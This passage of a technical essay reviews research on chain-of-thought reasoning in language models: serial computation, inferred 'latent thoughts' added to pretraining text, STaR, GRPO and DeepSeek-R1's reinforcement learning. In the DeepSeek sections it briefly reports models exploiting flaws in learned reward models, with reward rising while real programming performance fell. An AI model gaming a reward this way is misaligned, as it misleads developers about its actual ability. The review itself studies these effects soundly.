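This result is weaker evidence against serial computation than it looks. A dot is always the same token, so it cannot carry an intermediate result back to the bottom of the stack as a written 10,569 can. It only gives the model another place to compute in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent operations is still no longer than the stack. If serial computation is why written steps help, dots should not help a model follow a ball through a long series of rearrangements. They could help with a problem that splits into many independent parts, such as checking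 every pair in a list of numbers, provided the model has learned how to use them, but Wei and colleagues' models had only the examples in the prompt to learn from.

Pfau and colleagues found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that filler of this kind does help on some tasks. Neither locality nor imitation explains this, because a dot doesn't state a fact that could link two others, and it doesn't resemble a worked solution. Some of the benefit of writing before an answer can therefore come from computation that the written tokens don't describe. A later section discusses whether ordinary written steps reflect the model's own computation. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists this paper and many others on written reasoning.

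### Where steps do not help

Sprague and colleagues' *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024) reports that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. This fits the serial computation explanation, since arithmetic and symbol manipulation have many steps that depend on earlier ones. It is harder to explain by locality, because questions about history or everyday life also require combining facts from different documents.

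Kojima and colleagues' results show the same division. Writing out steps raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4% on a task about whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts each, accuracy seemed to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when they used a different phrase to draw out the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them, so most of the apparent gain came from how they asked for the answer. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K remained after the same change.

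One CommonsenseQA question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be found. Without steps, the model correctly chose a child's room. With steps, it reasoned that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so the car is likely to be in a house, and chose "house". Each step is true, but the task is to pick the most fitting answer, not just one that follows logically.

Writing out steps can do harm in arithmetic too. Kojima and colleagues saw the model reach the right answer, keep reasoning and change it to a wrong one. Wei and colleagues found little gain, or a loss, on problems that take a single step. In *Mind Your Step (By Step)* (2024), Liu and colleagues report that chain of thought can reduce performance on tasks where deliberation also makes people worse. The harm must come from what a particular model has learned to write. The complexity theorems cannot explain these results, because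 allowing more steps never shrinks the set of problems that some transformer can solve.

Longer chains give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each line right 98% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get all of a forty-line calculation right only about 45% of the time. Nye and colleagues argued that writing helps in one respect, because writing down a definite number stops small inaccuracies inside the network from building up. However, a wrong digit causes errors in every line that uses it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a scratchpad grows with the calculation and can become hard to use reliably, and that nothing in the method checks whether each line follows from the last. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write much longer chains and correct themselves along the way.

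### What a model can express and what it learns

Feng and colleagues can specify the weights of their five-layer transformer, but whether training would ever produce such weights is a separate question. Merrill and Sabharwal's results also concern what transformers can express rather than what they learn.

Written steps should make learning easier as well. Trained on answers alone, a model has to learn $p(a \mid x)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the problem $x$, in one piece. With steps $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the chain rule divides the task:

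$$p(s_1, \dots, s_k, a \mid x) = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\right] p(a \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

Each factor can be simple even when $p(a \mid x)$ is not. In the multiplication example, a mistake in 3523 × 70 raises the loss on that line, so training can correct the mistake much more precisely than it could from a wrong digit in the final product.

Feng and colleagues compared training models to answer directly with training them on step-by-step solutions. They used arithmetic, linear equations and two standard computer science problems: finding the longest increasing sequence that can be left after deleting numbers from a list, and finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Those trained on enough step-by-step solutions learned all four tasks and also handled inputs longer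 than any in training.

Multiplication shows most clearly that ability in principle is not enough. The theorems do not rule out a transformer multiplying in one go, yet transformers have trouble learning to do so. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai et al., 2025) traces the difficulty to long-range dependencies, such as those of the fourth digit of 19,633,679.

Models can complete some short tasks without writing out intermediate steps. Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimated how long these tasks can be for frontier models, and Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* reports the result as about three minutes, at a 50% success rate. That would include a lot of mental arithmetic but very little of the work Newman had in mind.

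### Steps that nobody thought

None of the three explanations requires the steps to be a record of human thinking. Nye and colleagues' Python traces list every variable after every line, as a debugging program would, and few programmers read code that way. For 3523 × 5573, a model could also use the fact that the two numbers lie 1,025 either side of 4,548:

$$3523 \times 5573 = 4548^2 - 1025^2 = 20{,}684{,}304 - 1{,}050{,}625 = 19{,}633{,}679$$

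Hardly anyone multiplies like this, but the lines serve the same purpose as the four partial products, since each is easier to work out than the whole problem and the last follows from the others. Models need intermediate results that they can produce and use, which may differ from the steps an author left out.

Knowing how to do a task may not be enough to write steps that help a model do it. Three members of Wei's team tried to write worked examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. All three could presumably reverse such a list themselves, but two of them couldn't find steps that worked for the model. The third wrote a chain of thought that let the model solve the task perfectly.

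## Inferring unwritten thoughts from finished text

Most documents lack the kind of scratch work that explained the 5 in the limit proof. Several research teams have therefore had language models guess at the missing work, and then trained models on the documents and guesses together. They call such a guess a latent thought, meaning an unwritten thought assumed to lie behind a passage.

If $X$ is the passage and $Z$ the thought behind it, the probability of both together is

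$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$$

where $p(Z)$ is the probability of having the thought and $p(X \mid Z)$ is the probability of writing the passage after having it. An ordinary language model learns only $p(X)$, the sum of this product over every thought that could have led to the passage. In the limit proof, $p(X)$ is low at the 5 because the author could have chosen other numbers, while $p(X \mid Z)$ is close to 1 there. The difficulty is that nobody wrote $Z$ down. Researchers need a way of working backwards from the passage, which they write as $q(Z \mid X)$, the probability of guessing a thought after reading the text.

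### Guessing the thoughts behind web pages

The clearest test of the idea is by Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They worked with web pages about mathematics, as follows:

1. They cut each page at sentence boundaries into chunks of between 1 and 20 sentences, with an average of about eight.
2. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, each chunk together with the three chunks before it, and asked for the thoughts behind the new chunk. The prompt requests missing background knowledge and the reasoning underneath each claim.
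3. They placed the thought before or after its chunk at random. A thought that comes first teaches a model to think and then write, which is $p(Z, X)$. A thought that comes afterwards teaches it to infer thoughts from text, which is $q(Z \mid X)$. A marker shows which order applies, so one model can learn both.
4. They trained the model on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.

One page on principal component analysis, a method of summarising data with fewer numbers, includes an instruction to centre the data first. The inferred thought adds that off-centre data would distort the variances the method relies on. A good teacher might mention this, but the writer may not have been thinking about it.

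Ruan and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 480 million tokens of these pages. The thoughts added about 1.1 billion tokens. They trained every version in the table on 8 billion tokens in total, so most versions went through the same text several times.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
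| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Inferred thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Passages with their own inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Step-by-step paraphrases accounted for 13.6 points of the rise from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH, so the rise is weaker support for latent thoughts than it looks. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the latent thoughts and the paraphrases, but the paraphrases don't attempt to reconstruct what an author was thinking. The 5.7% baseline was also low because that model was trained on the same pages up to 16 times. When trained on new pages instead, it scored about twice as high.

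The last two rows show that matching each thought to the passage beside it made a difference of only three points on MATH but more than 13 on GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues also retested their best model without the thought markers, so that it had to reason in ordinary text. Its MATH score fell to 20.3%, barely above the step-by-step paraphrases. They conclude that models should keep thoughts separate from text. The drop also implies that much of the advantage depends on letting the model reason at test time in the format it practised.

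### Models that improve their own guesses

GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than TinyLlama, which may simply have learned mathematics from a better mathematician. To reduce this dependence, Ruan and colleagues had TinyLlama write its own thoughts in repeated rounds. In each round the current model writes four guesses for every chunk and gives each one a weight:

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

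They then pick one guess at random, favouring those with larger weights, and train the next model on the chosen thoughts.

Suppose the model is equally likely to produce either of two guesses, with $q = 0.1$ for each. The first repeats the passage word for word, which makes the passage very predictable, with $p(X \mid Z) = 0.9$. But a person is unlikely to think it beforehand, so $p(Z) = 0.0001$. The second states a general rule, with $p(Z) = 0.02$ and $p(X \mid Z) = 0.3$. The weights are 0.0009 and 0.06, so the rule is about 67 times as likely to be chosen. Real texts have far smaller probabilities, but the comparison works the same way.

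The average of $w$ over all possible guesses is exactly $p(X)$. With $K$ guesses, this gives

$$\log p(X) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\right]$$

and the right-hand side gets closer to the left as $K$ grows. Writing more guesses should therefore produce better thoughts, and MATH scores did rise when Ruan and colleagues went from one guess to two, four and eight. Statisticians call this alternation between inferring hidden quantities and refitting the model expectation-maximisation.

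In the most controlled version, every round used the same 1.92 billion tokens of web pages and restarted from the original TinyLlama, so only the quality of the thoughts could change. MATH scores improved for three rounds and then levelled off, though the fourth round still showed a gain after fine-tuning on MATH's training problems. The models also beat one given the same total amount of training on the raw pages. On GSM8K, scores fell from round to round but stayed above those for raw text, and the decline disappeared after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text made the models worse at understanding word problems.

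These runs still used a teacher at the start, when TinyLlama trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts about a separate 240 million tokens before the first round. The later improvement came from the model itself, but the only comparison was with raw text. A model that paraphrased its own training pages might also have improved.

### Where the thought goes and who writes it

Quiet-STaR, an earlier method that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the model closer to a writer's position than GPT-4o-mini, which had read the passage it was explaining. In Quiet-STaR, the model produces a thought before it sees the text that follows, and reinforcement learning favours thoughts that make the next tokens easier to predict. The drawback is that the model must generate thoughts during training, whereas Ruan and colleagues could prepare theirs in advance on many separate machines.

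In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead put the thought after the whole document. They prompted a model to simulate an expert analysing the text, so the thought is a reader's. It cannot help the new model predict the document, because the document comes first.

Wang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on documents with added thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the model trained on documents alone, though it saw only about a third as many documents. They point out that its average over five tests came close to that of Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on 150 times as many tokens. But the thoughts were written by Qwen3-8B, an already trained reasoning model, and the comparison doesn't count the training that Qwen3-8B needed. They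 also didn't test paraphrases or summaries by Qwen3-8B in place of the thoughts.

In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) report the most direct check on the teacher's role. They trained Google's Gemma2-9B on thoughts written by its own instruction-tuned version, so the teacher was no larger than the student. They used 150,000 short texts on science and mathematics and 150,000 extracts from American court opinions. They prompted the teacher to write in the style of somebody thinking, with hesitations, decisions and checks.

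On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the model scored 69.1% after training on the scientific texts with thoughts and 67.3% after training on the texts alone. With the court opinions, it scored 68.1% with thoughts and 66.7% without. The advantage remained when Ishibashi and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens. It came mostly from the questions that GPT-4o had rated hardest, where thoughts added 7.9 points for both kinds of text. Thoughts about court opinions also improved answers to science questions, which suggests that the model was learning a habit of reasoning as well as law.

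A teacher of the same size can still have learned more, however. The instruction-tuned Gemma had been trained with demonstrations and rewards that were not used to train the base model, and its thoughts could pass on some of what it learned. The test prompts also included sample thoughts in a format that only the models trained on thoughts had encountered during training.

### Megadocs

Learning to write out its reasoning can raise a model's scores on mathematics tests without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured prediction directly in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of general web text and recorded the loss on unseen web pages, with no thoughts added at test time.

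Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much larger model, to generate up to 32 additions per page. In one version, they used separate paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia. In another, they joined all the paraphrases of a page to the original to make one long document, or megadoc. In a third, they used Ruan and colleagues' prompt to insert inferred thoughts throughout the page. They expressed each result as data efficiency, an estimate of how much more real text a model trained without the additions would need to reach the same loss.

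| Additions, 32 per page | Data efficiency |
|---|---|
| Separate paraphrases | 1.48× |
| Paraphrases joined to the original page | 1.64× |
| Inferred thoughts inserted in the page | 1.80× |

Thoughts did best, but joining the paraphrases together, which involves no inference, gave half as much improvement over separate paraphrases. Kim and colleagues traced part of the benefit to longer training. Models with megadocs could train for about five times as many steps before they began to overfit, or memorise their training text at the expense of performance on new text. When the researchers trained every version with the settings that suited separate paraphrases, megadocs kept an advantage, but it no longer grew with the number of additions.

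### Invented histories for 300,000 repositories

Reconstructing how a program was written requires a whole sequence of decisions and actions, rather than the few sentences of thought that a web page needs between its paragraphs. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply such sequences for about 300,000 GitHub repositories. A different team built daVinci-Dev, which turned real pull requests into training samples.

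In one study, a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, was given a complete repository and simulated a team building the project. A main agent writes the requirements and decides the order in which to create the files. For each file it calls a sub-agent, which plans the file, reads any others it depends on and writes the code. In the published example, the project is a small calculator. The main agent reasons that the demonstration script needs the file with the `add` function, so it has that file written first.

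To keep the simulation from drifting, the researchers supplied the real file list, the dependencies between files and each file's structure, and replaced whatever code the model wrote with the real code. This makes the result accurate but also removes any mistakes from the simulated process. Each file appears in its final form the first time the sub-agent writes it, and no test ever fails. Zeng and colleagues describe debugging as part of what static code conceals, but the procedure doesn't restore it.

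They then improved the thoughts by search. For each step of a thought $z$, a model wrote two alternatives, and the researchers measured how well each predicted the real code $x$. If the better one made the code more probable than the existing step did, they kept it. They went through the thoughts three times, looking for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \log p(x \mid z)$$

Unlike the weight $w$ in Ruan and colleagues' method, this rule contains no $p(z)$, so it doesn't penalize a thought that reveals the code. A line-by-line description of the answer would do very well under it. Thoughts in the sub-agents' part of the record grew from about 900 tokens to 2,300 on average, but the added length could be either better reasoning or more detailed hints.

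For the test, Zeng and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20 billion tokens. They kept 88% of the text the same in each run and filled the other 12% with raw code from the repositories, the invented histories, or the histories after search. This controls for the choice of repositories and the amount of text. Because an average repository grew from 4,866 tokens to 12,083 in the searched version, the raw-code text could cover more projects.

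| Test | Raw code | Invented history | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, 16,000 tokens | 86.9 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| Ruler, 32,000 tokens | 83.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Ruler, 64,000 tokens | 61.0 | 58.1 | 61.8 |
| Helmet, 16,000 tokens | 60.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Helmet, 32,000 tokens | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Helmet, 64,000 tokens | 57.1 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
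| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| MATH | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 66.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| AGIEval (human exams) | 35.8 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| APTBench (skills agents need) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

Ruler and Helmet test how well a model uses long documents, and the searched histories beat raw code on them by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Zeng and colleagues write that both kinds of history outperformed raw code on Ruler at every length, but the unsearched histories scored 2.9 points lower than raw code at 64,000 tokens. On HumanEval, the gain of 2.4 points amounts to solving four more of the 164 problems. An existing training mix without the added repositories scored 16.5 on HumanEval, so adding raw code had already raised the score by 18 points.

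Search made the result slightly worse on APTBench, the test closest to the work that the histories imitate. The thoughts that best predicted the code were not the most useful for learning to plan and carry out a project. The table gives only one score for each version, and most of the differences are small enough that repeated training runs might rank the versions differently.

### What the gains come from

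An inferred thought has to fit the passage, but it may differ from what the author thought. In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' examples, a court explains why it will redact some prices from its decision. In the inferred thought, the writer considers a general appeal to confidentiality, finds it too vague, and then exclaims "Aha!" on realising that disclosure would help competitors. But the decision mentions that all three parties had agreed on the redactions, so the court may well have taken the reason from their filings rather than discovered it. Hanson made a similar mistake about Kepler, despite having far more evidence.

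Better inference would not remove this uncertainty. If several thoughts could have produced the same passage, a perfect $q(Z \mid X)$ would spread its probability over all of them. The order of the inferred thoughts may also be wrong, because the methods that insert thoughts into a page follow its final order. They don't represent a writer going back to change an earlier paragraph. Ruan and colleagues call their own version "myopic" and doubt that it captures how people plan a research paper or a novel.

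The author's real thoughts may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues got large gains from a reader's thoughts placed after the text, where they could not have been steps towards writing it. This favours the simpler explanation that the added text teaches by explaining the passage. To test this explanation, researchers could have one model write both an inferred thought and an equally long explanation for each passage, then put them in the same place between the same markers. Ruan and colleagues' step-by-step paraphrases come close to this test, but they replaced the original text and did not use the markers.

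The evidence on teachers is mixed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the thoughts with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the student did better on six of eight tests, tied on one and did worse on one. A larger teacher is therefore not always better, but both teachers had learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student gained more from the same additions than a 300-million-parameter one, the opposite of what they would expect if the additions only helped weak students catch up. They were still more concerned about that possibility for inferred thoughts than for paraphrases.

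There is also a theoretical objection to models teaching themselves, which is that a model's guesses about a text cannot contain information that was in neither the text nor the model's earlier training. However, a real learner doesn't extract everything its text contains. A thought can spell out a consequence that the model could have worked out but had not yet learned to use, much as a student learns from doing exercises without being told anything new. On this view, the gain comes from the extra computation, and writing thoughts is a way to use it. Kim and colleagues' results show that this can happen in training alone, since their models wrote no thoughts during the test. In the other studies, models could also reason before answering, so their scores combine what they learned with the benefit of writing more.

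None of these comparisons includes a real record of the author's process. The repositories offer the best chance of adding one because they come with commit histories. Researchers could have the same model write thoughts for the real sequence of commits and for an invented sequence ending in the same code, then train separate models on equal amounts of each. If models learned more from the real sequences, the original process would contain something that the invented ones lacked.

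## How reinforcement learning produces reasoning traces

Researchers who inferred thoughts from finished text judged each thought by the passage it was supposed to explain. Problems with known answers allow a simpler test. A developer can have a model write its own chains of thought, check the final answers with a program, and train the model to make chains that reach the right answer more probable. This requires an answer key, but no record or reconstruction of how a person solved the problem. The long chains that result are called reasoning traces, as are chains from models trained to copy them.

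### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of this idea. The method started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about ten worked examples.

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for every training question, with the examples in its prompt.
2. The researchers keep the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they reveal the answer and ask for a chain that leads to it. They keep this chain too if it arrives there, but remove the hint.
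4. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept, then repeat the process with the resulting model.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy to 72.5%. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly scored 60.0%, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On the GSM8K word problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers.

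Checking only the answer lets bad reasoning through. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so about a fifth of random guesses are right, and some of the chains that passed just asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied chains, they got more right answers from wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the model's working became nonsense. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR for comparison, reports that training for accuracy in this way often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. The model also has to get occasional answers right at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start learning this way even on addition.

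### Group-relative policy optimisation

STaR discards wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, learns from failures as well. The model writes a group of $G$ chains for the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of chain $i$ is

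$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at 3523 × 5573 and gets four right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right chain has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right chain | Advantage of a wrong chain |
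|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

A single success on a hard problem therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If all 16 chains get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

Apart from two safeguards, training then moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla \log \pi(o_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to chain $o_i$ for problem $q$, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction of change that increases it fastest. Fine-tuning on human solutions follows the same expression, with people's solutions in place of the model's chains and every $A_i$ equal to 1. STaR roughly amounts to setting $A_i$ to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. One safeguard in GRPO limits how much a single update can change a chain's probability. The other penalises the model for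 drifting too far from a reference copy.

The reward does not depend on how the model words its steps. A chain that contains a mistake and then a correction receives full reward if its final answer is right, although Uesato and colleagues' step labels would have penalised it. But the advantage applies to the whole chain, so the mistake becomes slightly more probable along with the correction. Training needs many chains to favour the steps that appear more often in successes than in failures.

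### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. They used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering and to put its reasoning between two markers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a right answer and one for using the markers.

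For mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with the answer key, and for programming it ran tests. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. They also decided against a trained reward model for reasoning tasks because they had found that models learn to exploit its flaws during long training. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 chains for each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million in total.

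The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Lucky guesses explain little of the gain, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

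The chains grew steadily longer during training, often reaching thousands of tokens, although length was not part of the reward. This fits the explanation that written steps give a transformer more serial computation. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

R1-Zero also began to re-examine its earlier steps. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Some of this increase came from the chains getting longer, since the list includes ordinary words like "but" and "however". The change in "wait" is more informative, because the word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000, around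 the time the length limit doubled.

In the paper's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model has to solve

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The model squares both sides of the equation twice and reaches $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. The excerpt shows the model abandoning one line of work and beginning another, which published solutions rarely show. We can't tell whether the model had noticed a mistake, because the fourth-degree equation is correct and the published excerpt omits what came just before the "wait".

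R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining text. The reward did not discourage switching, because a correct answer earned the same reward even if the English solution contained a Chinese sentence.

### How R1 became readable

DeepSeek put people back into the process for the model it released to the public as R1. Guo and colleagues collected thousands of problems, had R1-Zero solve them, and kept the chains with right answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on this material before starting reinforcement learning again.

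They also added a reward for consistent language, equal to the fraction of words in the chain that are in the target language. If 100 words of a 2,000-word English chain were Chinese, the reward would be 0.95. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

Next they collected about 600,000 correct solutions to reasoning problems from the improved model, much as STaR does. They combined these with 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, for another round of fine-tuning. A second round of reinforcement learning followed. The table shows how these stages affected scores on AIME and IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

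| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| After fine-tuning on rewritten chains | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Some of what looks human in R1's traces is a style that DeepSeek chose. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 writes "I" more often because the researchers thought users would find it more engaging. They acknowledge that this may lead people to trust the model too much.

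### Why developers moved away from human-written chains

OpenAI credited o1's reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues give more detailed reasons for avoiding human-written reasoning chains, which are expensive to collect and carry over people's biases. A model that imitates them may also be limited to human methods and skill. Newman expected the same limit from recordings of people at work.

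They also object that human-written answers "often omit critical reasoning components such as explicit reflection and verification steps," which is close to the central claim about finished text. The GSM8K solution to the Jeff and Brad problem, for example, lacks a final check. STaR also provides some evidence about quality. Online workers who were shown explanations of CommonsenseQA answers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's to the human-written ones from Rajani and colleagues' collection. Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard it is to get people to write good explanations, and did not claim that their model explained things as well as people can.

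But Guo and colleagues did not test the same base model after training it on an equally large set of careful, human-written reasoning chains. Their closest comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model with more conventional post-training and scored 39.2% on AIME. The two models also differ in many ways besides who wrote their training examples.

For tasks such as writing, where programs could not check the answers, DeepSeek still used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Longer training with a reward model trained to recognise helpful answers raised the reward while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing each attempt takes a long time, and R1's improvement over DeepSeek-V3 was much smaller there than in mathematics.

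### Where the backtracking came from

R1-Zero's post-training used no human-written reasoning chains, but the model it started from had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started without any human games. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining text contained a lot of written-out reasoning, which let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

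*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much the starting model matters. It compares two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

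They then looked for four habits in the models' chains:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Qwen checked and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama did little of either throughout.

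To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they contained the habits. Training on empty chains or chains of meaningless filler left its score at 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not cause the improvement. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two, perhaps because trial and error helps more than planning in Countdown.

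A result from Kong and colleagues helps to explain why the starting point matters so much. If a model includes some step in a fraction $p$ of its chains, and chains with that step succeed more often by an amount $\Delta$, then the training signal in favour of the step is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\Delta$$

If backtracking helps two models equally, one that backtracks in 20% of its chains gets about 160 times as strong a signal as one that backtracks in 0.1% of them. A model that never backtracks ($p = 0$) gets no signal.

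Qwen's habits could have come from ordinary web pages. Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to contain more of the four habits, and Llama again improved as much as Qwen. At least for mathematics, this counts against the premise that finished text omits the steps of the work. Evidently, enough pages show someone checking a result or switching approach that a model can learn from them, though Llama needed more such pages than its original training provided.

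### New abilities or old ones

If the habits are already present, reinforcement learning might only make a model use them more reliably. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each attempt, it will solve it at least once with probability $1 - (1 - s)^k$. If reinforcement learning raises $s$ from 2% to 50%, the model becomes 25 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the base model would still solve the problem within 256 attempts about 99% of the time.

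According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when $k$ is large. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though they were hardly beyond its ability, since it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability, because with enough attempts the model may reach a right answer through wrong reasoning.

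*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its performance close to that of its reinforcement-trained version. Two tokens could hardly teach a model to reason, so the ability must largely have been there already. Reinforcement learning also seems to affect few tokens. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites an analysis in which it materially affected fewer than 3% of token positions, and the tokens it promoted were always among the base model's five most likely choices.

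Small changes can add up, however. In a 5,000-token chain, 3% of positions is 150 choices. If a solution depended on all 150 and the base model made each one correctly 80% of the time, it would make them all correctly about three times in $10^{15}$ attempts. In practice, the base model would never produce the solution, even though it was likely to make each choice correctly.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the parts of a task that a model can already do. A model that gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time completes the sequence in 3% of attempts. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% increases that to 60%. Kong and colleagues found something similar in their string-editing tasks, where models learned to combine familiar operations in sequences longer than any in training. They got the best results when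 reinforcement learning concentrated on combinations missing from the demonstrations, provided that the demonstrations had covered every individual operation.

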